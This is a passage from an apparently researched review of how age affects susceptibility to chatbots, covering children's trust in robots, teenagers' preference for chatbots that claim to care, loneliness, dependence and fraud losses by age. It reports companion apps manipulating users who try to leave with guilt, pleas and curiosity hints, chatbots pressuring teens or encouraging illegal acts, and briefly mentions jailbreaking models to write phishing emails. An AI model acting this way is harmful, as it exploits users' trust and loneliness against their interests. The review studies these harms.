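Other experiments also found that young children keep track of who has been right. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 a robot and a person naming familiar objects. The children then preferred the new words given by whichever had been accurate, and tended to favour the robot when both had been. *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant* (Li and Yow, 2024) tested 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore and found that the younger ones trusted an inaccurate person more than an inaccurate robot. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) found little difference in how far preschool and school-age children trusted a human or robot playmate.

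Children also become more selective with age about which machines they ask for facts. In *The Minds That Matter*, children chose between a robot described as able to think and one described as having feelings. For factual questions, they began to favour the thinking robot at about seven and a half, and the preference grew with age. For social questions, they chose the two equally often. Choosing this way is sensible when the robots are described honestly, but a chatbot can present itself as both clever and caring.

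The bigger difficulty is that chatbot users often get no feedback when an answer is wrong. Children in these experiments either learned at once that the source was wrong or heard it misname something they already knew. A 12-year-old who asks a chatbot about a diet or a war may never find out that the answer was wrong. Undergraduates in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed a reliable assistant over an unreliable one only when someone told them the correct answers, and there is no reason to expect children to do better without that help.

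An apology may also make children less suspicious. The 6- and 7-year-olds in the guessing game stayed more loyal to a robot that apologised for its errors than to a woman who apologised in the same words. Chatbots apologise readily when users correct them.

### A chatbot that talks like a friend

A chatbot can also gain influence by being likeable, and on this point there is evidence from early adolescence. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations about a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In the "relational" conversation, the chatbot said that it cared, that it was proud of the pupil and that it would always be there. In the "transparent" one, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings and spoke about what many students experience. Leaving out those who wanted neither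 chatbot or weren't sure, the choices were:

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Parents were twice as likely as their children to choose the transparent chatbot. This doesn't establish that adults are immune to flattery, because the paper describes the parents' question in two ways, once as a choice for their child and once as a choice for their own life. If they were choosing for their child, their answers reflect caution about the child and reveal little about their own tastes. Either way, more than half of the parents picked the chatbot that claimed to care.

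Adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study rated the relational chatbot higher on emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 5) and slightly higher on trust (3.95 against 3.64), but not reliably higher on helpfulness. The chatbot's wording raised their trust, which is worrying if that trust later makes them more likely to accept bad advice. The researchers did not test whether it does, and participants only read conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary pupil.

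Trust in the relational chatbot fell with age (correlation −0.147). Given the spread of ratings and ages, that is a drop of roughly 0.12 points a year, or nearly half a point between ages 11 and 15. The margin of error for that four-year drop runs from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 points. Age had no clear link with how human the chatbot seemed, so the older adolescents may have trusted it less for some reason other than finding it less human.

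Differences among adolescents of the same age also matter. Those who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one, and their families were less close by about half a standard deviation. This fits the view that loneliness can lead to dependence.

Two other findings suggest that trust in chatbots declines during the teens. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils built their own chatbots and said how much they trusted them. Middle-school pupils trusted theirs more than the quality of the design justified, while high-school pupils' trust matched quality more closely. But the two groups had different lessons in different settings, so age may not explain the difference. The advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to believe a chatbot's advice,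 according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*.

### What teenagers report

If younger teenagers trust chatbots more, they might also be harmed more by them. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a nationally representative survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin. The share who had used a chatbot did not differ meaningfully by age, but 13-year-olds reported several kinds of harmful experience more often than older teenagers did, including being pressured to reveal secrets and being encouraged to do something illegal or risky.

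According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, 23.1% felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot, and 18.7% said one had encouraged them to act unethically or illegally. Neuroscience News adds that younger teenagers are more likely to trust and act on what a chatbot tells them. That may be true, but the survey didn't ask whether anyone had done what a chatbot told them to do.

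Such reports are an imperfect measure of susceptibility, because people can only report manipulation they notice. A 17-year-old who was manipulated by a chatbot without realizing it would answer "no". The higher figures at 13 could also come from using different chatbots or asking them different things. Some teenagers also exaggerate in surveys for fun, and even a few of them can noticeably inflate the figures for rare experiences.

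Children start using AI chatbots well before 13. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids response to online harm* reports that 67% of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot or AI companion by 2025, and 29% had used one for guidance or information. A Common Sense Media survey that the broadcaster OPB covered in October 2026 found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one. Survey results differ on whether use rises during the teens. In one survey that Egypt Independent reports, 68% of 15- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with 57% of 13- and 14-year-olds.

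How young people use chatbots is also uncertain. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 49.2% of users said they had sought emotional or mental health support from them. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, which used records of what young people typed, found that they rarely sought help with psychological symptoms. Its sample was not representative, and the paper suggests that some young people may cope with distress through role-play without asking for help. But the survey figure doesn't measure regular use, since someone who had sought support only once could answer "yes".

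### The maturity argument

The argument for concentrating protection on minors has three premises: minors are more easily swayed than adults, the difference shrinks steadily as they grow up, and little of it remains by 18. Some of these premises have stronger evidence than others.

The first premise is probably true on average for social pressure and warmth. Children gave in to robots that adults ignored, and younger adolescents trusted the friendly chatbot more than older ones did. But the premise is doubtful as a general rule, since 6- and 7-year-olds dropped an inaccurate partner faster than adults did. Nobody knows whether it holds for sustained argument, which LLMs are especially good at.

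The best test of the other two premises is a study of peer influence. Earlier research had found that giving in to peer pressure peaks at about 14, but most of it asked about pressure to break rules, which confuses being easily led with wanting to misbehave. Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan tried to separate the two in *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (2007). They gave more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30 pairs of descriptions, such as people who go along with friends to keep them happy and people who refuse, and asked which was more like them. Resistance rose in a straight line between 14 and 18, with little sign of growth between 10 and 14 or between 18 and 30.

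This pattern contradicts a smooth decline in susceptibility, because nearly all the change falls within four years. If chatbots influenced children the way friends do, a 13-year-old would need about as much protection as a 10-year-old, and a 17-year-old considerably less than either. The pattern is also the best available evidence for a cutoff at 18, where susceptibility levels off.

But Steinberg and Monahan relied on people's descriptions of themselves, which Visser and Krosnick found can differ from how people behave. An 18-year-old may have learned that independence is admirable before becoming more independent. In the 2021 study of peer influence, which observed young people's choices instead, age made only a small difference.

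Much of friends' influence on teenagers comes from what they can withhold, such as an invitation or a place at the lunch table. A chatbot can't withhold these things, so a teenager who resists friends poorly might still resist a chatbot well. A companion app is more like a friend if it remembers everything the user confides and says it would miss them.

Even if susceptibility stops falling at 18, it isn't low among adults. If a conversation that moves adults by 9 points moved 15-year-olds by 13, growing up would remove less than a third of their susceptibility. Some research on political attitudes also suggests that people remain unusually changeable for several years after 18.

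### Calm reasoning and self-control

A cutoff age of 18 is a compromise between abilities that mature at different times. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Grace Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. The abilities behind logical thinking reached adult levels at around 16, but the ability to hold back in emotional, exciting or risky situations did so only after 18.

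How a chatbot tries to persuade someone determines which of these it engages. In the adult trials on politics, people read long, factual messages at their own pace, with nothing to lose by disagreeing. That calls mainly on calm reasoning, so 16-year-olds should be able to follow and weigh the arguments about as well as adults. But they will often know less about the subject, and adult reasoning gives only limited protection, since adults change their minds in these trials too.

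A teenager talking to a companion chatbot at midnight, after a fight with a parent, needs self-control more than logic. It takes self-control to say no to a chatbot that seems hurt, or to wait until morning before acting on its advice. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that companion apps can use guilt and curiosity to influence users. An age cutoff of 18 would be about two years later than necessary for calm reasoning and somewhat too early for self-control.

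The same chatbot may explain a fact and then plead with the user to stay, so regulators can't sort chatbots neatly into those that are safe at 16 and those that aren't. They could restrict emotional appeals up to a later age than ordinary argument, which would fit the evidence on maturity better than a single age limit. But researchers haven't yet measured self-control and susceptibility to a chatbot in the same teenagers, so the link between them is an inference, though a reasonable one.

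### Are teenagers harder to fool?

Many parents would object that their teenagers understand AI better than they do and are more skeptical of it, and they may be partly right. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, half of American teenagers said they did not trust information or advice from AI companions. In Kim and colleagues' study of families, 27 adolescents wanted to talk to neither chatbot, compared with 16 parents, though chance could explain the difference. Canadian voters who trusted AI less were also harder for it to persuade, so distrustful teenagers could be more resistant than their parents.

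The argument based on familiarity with AI is weaker. In the same families, 94% of the adolescents and nearly all the parents had used a general-purpose chatbot, and companion apps were only slightly more common among the adolescents (58% against 52%). Families who answer surveys online are more comfortable with technology than most, so the gap may be wider in other families. But even a wide gap might not matter, since frequent use of AI doesn't seem to protect people from being deceived by it.

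Distrust also protects people only if it is selective, and the extra distrust among the youngest adults in Fan and colleagues' study was mostly of correct answers. A teenager with the same habit would reject a chatbot's good advice without being any safer from its bad advice. Parents can't assume that a child who scoffs at a chatbot's homework help will also dismiss its sympathy.

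## Loneliness, attachment to chatbots and dependence

A chatbot can influence someone through attachment, without convincing them by argument. A widower who talks to the same companion app every evening may follow its suggestion to skip a family lunch because he is fond of it and would feel he was letting it down if he refused. McGuire's formula doesn't cover this, because the widower hasn't understood or accepted any reasons. If such influence works mainly on people who lack company, it should vary with age more as loneliness does than as political persuasion does.

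In the usual account, someone who needs company turns to a chatbot, starts treating it as a person, becomes attached to it, returns to it daily and ends up deferring to it. Surveys and a few experiments support parts of the early steps. The last step, from attachment to deference, matters most for persuasion but has the least evidence.

### How attached people become

Some users of companion apps become very attached to their companions. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews studies of Replika, an app that offers a single ongoing companion. Its users felt closer to the companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to other people, including strangers.

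These Replika users show how strong attachment can be, but because they had chosen the app and stayed with it, they can't show how common it is. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, surveyed a broader group of 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that. But 59% would rather talk to friends or family, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. More than a third thought the chatbot agreed with them too much, so many users notice flattery even from a chatbot they like.

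De Freitas adds that companion apps can make people want to look after them by producing messages that express loneliness or hurt. He suggests that this could affect older people who have lost family or pets, and adolescents, who are sensitive to social cues before they have full self-control. Vulnerability would then follow a U-shape, higher among the young and the old. Younger adolescents' greater trust in a chatbot that talks like a friend is consistent with this pattern. For older people, he offers a plausible reason but no comparison between ages.

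### Loneliness by age

The best-known evidence also suggests that loneliness follows a U shape over adult life, falling on average from young adulthood until about 50 and then rising. This finding comes from *Do We Become More Lonely With Age?* (Graham, Beck and Jackson, 2024), which combined nine long-running surveys in which 128,118 people aged 13 to 103 reported their loneliness several times.

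The rise in loneliness in later life is better supported than the fall after youth. The estimate of the curve comes from eight of the surveys and 69,732 people, and two of the steepest curves among them come from surveys designed for people over 50. A parabola fitted mainly to older people will show loneliness rising towards youth whether or not young people are lonely. Only three of the eight surveys include teenagers. The German one shows a slight U, the Dutch one shows no reliable curve and the Australian one shows a slight upside-down U.

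*A Robustness Report of "Do We Become More Lonely With Age?"* reproduced the pooled estimate of the curve, 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.13). The average U-shaped curve could therefore be less than a third as deep as estimated, or nearly twice as deep.

Mays, Scott and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the young end of the age range in *Temporal Trends in Loneliness Across Four Decades in the Framingham Heart Study*. They analysed 30,186 answers that participants in this American study gave between 1980 and 2019.

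| Age | Lonely at least once a week |
|---|---|
| 25–34 | 26.6% |
| 35–44 | 22.5% |
| 45–54 | 20.6% |
| 55–64 | 18.3% |
| 65–74 | 16.5% |
| 75–84 | 23.1% |
| 85–94 | 33.7% |

The shape persisted across the four decades, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual generation. But here loneliness is lowest between 65 and 74, soon after retirement, not around 50. Recent surveys also find a lot of loneliness among the young, including one described in *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study* (Parker, 2026).

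By contrast, *Roles of Self‐Stigma and Meaning in the Relationship Between Age and Loneliness*, which used answers from 6,875 people in the BBC Loneliness Experiment, found an inverted U, with loneliness highest at about 39. People chose to take part in that survey, and lonely people in midlife may have been especially keen to. The literature review *Risk factors for loneliness* found mixed results on age, and notes that the link is often very weak and can disappear once researchers adjust for other risk factors. Some of those factors, such as bereavement and poor health, help explain why very old people are lonely, so adjusting for them hides part of the effect of age.

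If loneliness made people easier to influence, the groups of most concern would be people over 85 and, less certainly, people in their twenties, and a rule for under-18s would cover neither group.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Lonely people don't necessarily become dependent on chatbots, so researchers measure dependence separately. In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one questionnaire to measure emotional dependence and another to measure problematic use, which is compulsive use that harms other parts of life (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Neither questionnaire measures whether people do what a chatbot suggests.

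In the trial, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics or anything they chose. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

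Heavier users of ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it, even after adjusting for their starting scores. The link with dependence was the strongest. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and the adjustment wouldn't account for that.

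Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But comparing them at equal time undoes some of the random assignment, because people with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users averaged 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, whereas six minutes was typical for a voice user. The text users may look worse partly because they were a keener group.

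Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on topics they chose freely. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. So people may come to rely on a chatbot by confiding in it or by asking it for advice and ideas, and a safeguard that covers only companion apps could miss the second group.

Older participants were slightly more dependent at the end of the study (β = 0.02, p < 0.01). This result came from an exploratory analysis of many traits. The participants' average age was 39.9, with a standard deviation of 11.6, so if their ages followed a bell curve, only about 15 were over 65. The result is therefore some evidence of how 50-year-olds compare with 30-year-olds, but almost none about people over 85, the loneliest group in the Framingham study.

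### Age and problematic use a year later

A smaller study followed people for longer and also found more signs of problematic use among older users. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 American adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. The survey measured how strongly participants agreed with ten statements about problems such as losing sleep over AI, hiding their use from family and putting off necessary tasks.

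Suh and colleagues tested nine traits as predictors of problematic use, including gender, education, impulsivity and mental health. Only age remained significant after correction for multiple tests (β = 0.24), with older people reporting more problematic use. Loneliness, measured 14 months earlier, added almost nothing to the prediction (β = 0.01).

Given the spread of ages, that is an increase of about 0.2 points per decade on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 1.62, and just seven people scored above the neutral midpoint. Most older participants with higher scores were therefore disagreeing less firmly with the statements, not reporting a serious problem. A high score can also reflect harmless use, since someone who spends more and more time with AI may have found more work for it. Suh and colleagues cite critics who say heavy use should be called an addiction only if there is evidence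 of lost control or real harm.

The sample included only three participants aged 18 to 25 and four over 65, so it can't show what happens at either end of adult life. About two-thirds were between 26 and 45. The 35 people from the original experiment who didn't return were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition than those who did. If they included the people who struggled most with AI, problematic use could look more concentrated among older people than it is.

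The estimate for loneliness is close to zero (β = 0.01) but imprecise. Its confidence interval (−0.13 to 0.15) overlaps the one for age (0.12 to 0.36), so loneliness could matter as much as age. People who were lonely at the follow-up did report more problematic use (r = 0.29). Their loneliness may have begun during the year, problematic use may have caused it, or something else may have caused both.

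People's reasons for using AI predicted their later scores much better than their loneliness did. Those who said they used it at all for company scored about half a point higher a year later than those who didn't. Many lonely people never turn to AI for company, and some people with plenty of friends do. The broadcaster KEYT describes a similar result from a study of young people, in which loneliness and number of friends barely predicted dependent use but feeling like a burden to others did. A chatbot may appeal to someone who feels that way because they don't have to worry about tiring it out.

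### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps also use tactics that keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps, including Replika and Character.ai, replied manipulatively 37% of the time on average, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so a companion can work without these tactics.

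They then tested the replies on 1,161 adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the experiment. Each person said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Time before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
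| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, though by less than a minute and a half on average. The hint worked by making people curious about the "one more thing", and almost anyone would ask what it was. Some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that people had continued and found that three-quarters of those people had repeated that they wanted to go.

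In another experiment with 1,160 Americans, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. This suggests that people don't need to be attached to a chatbot for it to delay them, so a middle-aged adult with a full social life may be susceptible too. But ten extra minutes of conversation is a weak proxy for attachment, and guilt might matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

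Market pressure probably won't remove the hint, the most effective tactic. In a final experiment, the hint made no detectable difference to people's wish to stop using the app, while people who read the role-played grab rated that wish 28 points higher, out of 100, than people who read a neutral reply. These results are averages for adults who were, on the whole, in their forties, so they don't show whether older or lonelier people stay longer.

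### Which comes first

Young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than those who don't, according to a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third of respondents had used AI as a companion. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one used an AI companion, about four in five companion users would still have such a friend.

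The survey doesn't show whether loneliness led people to use AI or using AI made them lonelier. Both may be true, or something else, such as anxiety, may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. These possibilities call for different responses, since taking the chatbot away helps only if it is causing some of the harm.

The best evidence that AI use itself adds to loneliness comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. The 14-day group became less lonely (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI.

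Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked other people for help instead, which can lead to a chat in a way that asking ChatGPT usually doesn't. But participants knew they were giving something up and may have made plans to fill the time. The effect is also small, and we can't infer from it what would happen to someone who gave up a chatbot companion they confided in.

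There is good evidence that chatbot companions relieve loneliness for a while. In experiments that De Freitas summarises, talking to one helped about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of daily use, people felt better after each session, but the benefit didn't build up. In another study, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. *The Star's Lonely? (2026)* describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that chatbot use did not make them less lonely, though De Freitas points out that the study had no comparison group without AI.

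These findings are compatible, because someone who talks to a companion chatbot may feel better that night and still be lonelier months later if he has stopped phoning his sister. The effect depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. A student in a hall of residence could talk to the people next door instead, while a housebound woman of 88 may have no one to call.

Older people may therefore have more to gain, and some evidence suggests that they benefit from artificial company. Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, randomly assigned 40 residents of a care home in New Zealand to the home's usual activities or to sessions with Paro, a robot seal that can't talk or give advice. Over 12 weeks, loneliness fell in the robot group compared with the others. New York State's Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among older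 people who received ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, but that figure came from a rollout, not a randomised trial.

### Are attached people easier to persuade?

The studies of dependence don't show whether dependent users are easier to persuade. Fang and colleagues, Suh and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues measured how people felt and how much they used AI, but none of them tried to change anyone's mind. De Freitas and colleagues changed behaviour, but only by getting people to stay in a chat a little longer. In his 2026 review, De Freitas still only predicts that attachment strengthens such tactics, and leaves the prediction for others to test.

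Trust provides an indirect link between dependence and persuasion. People who trusted ChatGPT more in Fang and colleagues' trial were more dependent on it, and Canadian voters who trusted AI more were easier for it to persuade. But the two findings come from different people, and even in a single group they wouldn't establish that dependent people are easier to persuade. If trust correlated at 0.3 with both dependence and persuasion, the correlation between those two could be anything from −0.82 to 1. Fang and colleagues also measured trust at the end of the month, so dependence may have produced the trust.

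Attachment might even make some kinds of persuasion harder. Users often like a companion because it agrees with them, and they could lose their affection for one that began to argue against their politics. It would be easier for a companion to encourage something they already half wanted to do, such as avoiding a difficult relative or buying an upgrade. If so, attached users would seem no more persuadable than anyone else in a trial about taxes, even though they were easier to influence in daily life.

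A proper test would have to create attachment in randomly chosen people, because people who are already attached differ from others in many ways. Researchers could give half the participants a warm companion chatbot for a month and the other half a plain assistant. Each system would then make the same harmless recommendation to some of its users and none to the rest. If attachment matters, the recommendation should have a larger effect in the companion group. Recruiting enough people in their twenties, fifties and eighties would show whether the difference varies with age. Researchers should record what people do as well as what they believe, since someone who goes along with a companion to please it may not have changed their mind. Actions also matter more than beliefs in fraud, where isolation is a risk factor.

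## From persuasion to financial loss

To lose money to a scam, a person must believe a story and then act on it. In the trials of AI persuasion, acting cost participants little, such as part of a £1 bonus. Fraud victims may hand over their savings, and government agencies report these losses in dollars. But those figures leave out failed attempts, so they alone aren't enough to determine how easily people of a given age fall for scams.

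Younger adults seem to lose money to fraud more often, while older adults lose more each time. Among older adults, a small share suffer most of the losses.

### Who reports losing money

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public. According to its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), Americans aged 60 and over were less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report losing money to fraud in 2024. They were much more likely to report a scam they had recognized without losing money, and about 74% of their reports mentioned no loss. This fits their good results in headline tests, but they may also just be more willing to report scams.

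Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* shows the same pattern in Illinois in 2025. Among people aged 19 and under who reported fraud, 41.5% had lost money, and their median loss was $129. Among those aged 80 and over, 16.0% had lost money, and their median loss was $1,500. These percentages cover only people who filed reports, so they exclude teenagers who ignore a fake text and don't report it.

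Nationally, the median loss in 2024 was about $417 for people in their twenties, $1,000 for people in their seventies, and $1,650 for people aged 80 and over, according to FTC data reported by AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans.

In 2025, the latest year with totals, people aged 60 and over reported losing just over $3 billion to fraud, up from about $600 million in 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). People under 30 reported losing nearly $500 million, and the median loss for those in their twenties was $305 (*Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025*).

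A small share of very large losses makes up most of the older group's total. About 123,000 of their reports included a loss, and the average was about $24,000, but most of the losses were under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). The 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money lost, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). That works out to about $310,000 for each of those 6,769 people and $8,000 for each of the others. There were only 1,136 losses of that size in 2020, so the increase in the total is poor evidence that the typical older person has become easier to cheat.

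Which age group is more likely to report losing money also depends on the kind of scam. In 2024, people over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to tech support scams, nearly three times as likely to report losing it to prize or lottery scams, and 39% more likely to report losing it to romance scams. Younger adults were more likely to report losses to fraudulent online shops, job offers and investments. Differences in exposure must explain some of this. People who aren't looking for work rarely encounter fake recruiters, and the FTC found that scams on people over 80 most often began with a phone call, while social media was the most common starting point for older adults as a whole.

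### How the size of the loss grows with age

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives internet crime figures for each decade of age up to 60. The averages below are total losses divided by the number of complaints, including those in which nobody lost anything.

| Age | Complaints | Total loss | Average loss | Average loss, investment fraud only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 | $19,000 |
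| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 | $27,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 | $51,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 | $84,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 | $137,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 | $208,000 |

The average loss rises from each age group to the next, with no sudden jump at 60. Some of these crimes, such as data breaches, don't require persuading the victim, but investment fraud does, and its losses rise just as steeply with age.

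I wouldn't read the rise in losses with age as a measure of gullibility, because people can only lose what they have or can borrow. Baby boomers, now aged about 62 to 80, hold around 51% of American wealth and millennials 11%, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). A 28-year-old who believes every word of an investment pitch may have only $3,000 to send.

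For the same reason, dollar losses are a bad measure of harm to minors. People aged 17 or younger filed 13,168 complaints and lost an average of $986, but 39% of their complaints were about extortion. Much of the extortion of young people involves threats to publish sexual images. People under 20 lost an average of about $115 per complaint of that kind, which reflects very little of the harm they suffered.

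The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. People over 60 made 14% of those complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. They made 20% of all complaints, so they may encounter AI scams or notice the AI less often. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Most of these cases probably involved a criminal using AI as a tool, not a chatbot persuading its own user.

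### The losses nobody reports

Only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a non-profit that handles consumer complaints), according to a study cited in the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Another study matched the victims in nine FTC cases to the complaints on file. It found that 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher.

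The FTC estimates the true total by dividing reported losses by these rates. For 2024, its figures imply that older adults reported about $34 million in losses under $1,000, $220 million in losses between $1,000 and $10,000, and $5.1 billion in larger losses. If victims report 2.0% of the smallest losses and 6.7% of all others, the true total is $81.5 billion. If they instead report every loss of $10,000 or more, it is $10.1 billion. Nearly all of the gap comes from uncertainty about how often people report losses of $10,000 or more, and none of the nine cases had an average loss that high. For 2025, the estimates range from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion.

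These estimates assume that people of every age report at the same rate. Younger people file few no-loss reports, which may mean they report less. If so, the records understate how often they lose money relative to older people. Scams hit younger adults at nearly twice the rate for seniors, according to a congressional report summarized in *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*.

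Among the very old, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Someone else filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. A relative who notices missing money can report it, but if a widow lives alone and is ashamed or still believes the story, her loss is likely to go unreported.

### Sending people fake phishing emails

Phishing means impersonating a trusted sender in a message to get people to click a link or give up information. Researchers can send harmless imitations to people of different ages and record who clicks, which avoids both under-reporting and differences in exposure.

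For *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (2019), Tian Lin, Natalie Ebner and colleagues sent 100 younger and 58 older internet users a simulated phishing email every day for 21 days. The participants didn't know that the emails were part of the study, and 43% clicked on at least one. If everyone had been equally likely to click, that would be a chance of only about 2.6% per email.

Older women clicked the most, but with only 58 older participants, the difference between older women and older men is tentative. Younger people clicked less as the three weeks went on, while older people did not, perhaps because only the younger group learned from experience. Older participants were also less aware of their own susceptibility.

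Didem Pehlivanoglu, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested 182 people aged 18 to 90 in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype, and lower cognition*. Older people were more vulnerable to phishing, both in a laboratory task and in their real inboxes. The effect was strongest among older people who had poor working memory and carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

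In contrast, *School of Phish* (2009), an earlier experiment by Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues, found that people aged 18 to 25 were consistently more likely to fall for simulated phishing emails than older participants. The team sent the emails to 515 students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University over 28 days. The older participants were mostly of working age, so all three results could be right if people resist phishing best in midlife. None of the experiments was large enough to show how susceptibility changes across all ages.

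Newer tests use messages written by AI. In 2025, the news agency Reuters and the researcher Fred Heiding sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received between one and three, according to *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims* (2025). Anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study. About 11% clicked, or roughly 12 people, with a margin of error from about 7% to 18%.

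The test had no younger comparison group, so it can't show whether older people are more vulnerable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails, but that result isn't directly comparable because the AI tailored each email to its recipient and the recipients came from a different pool. Even the ordinary control emails in that study drew clicks from 12%, about the same as the AI-written ones drew from the Californian volunteers.

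A click also doesn't mean that someone will lose money. They may click out of curiosity, see an odd page and close it. The experiments stop at the click for good ethical reasons, so they don't measure whether people would go on to pay.

### What changes in old age

The best-supported explanation for higher risk late in life is early cognitive decline, which can begin years before a dementia diagnosis. In *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2019), Patricia Boyle and colleagues at Rush University in Chicago followed 935 older people without dementia for about six years, during which 151 developed Alzheimer's dementia. The researchers measured scam awareness at the start by asking participants how much they agreed with five statements, such as that they had trouble ending a call from a telemarketer. Each extra point towards low awareness was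 associated with a rate of dementia about 56% higher, even after adjustment for cognitive test scores.

This suggests that trouble with scams can be an early sign of the disease, perhaps because handling a pushy stranger takes judgement, memory and self-control all at once. But the questionnaire is too crude to predict what will happen to any one person, and many people who listen politely to telemarketers are healthy.

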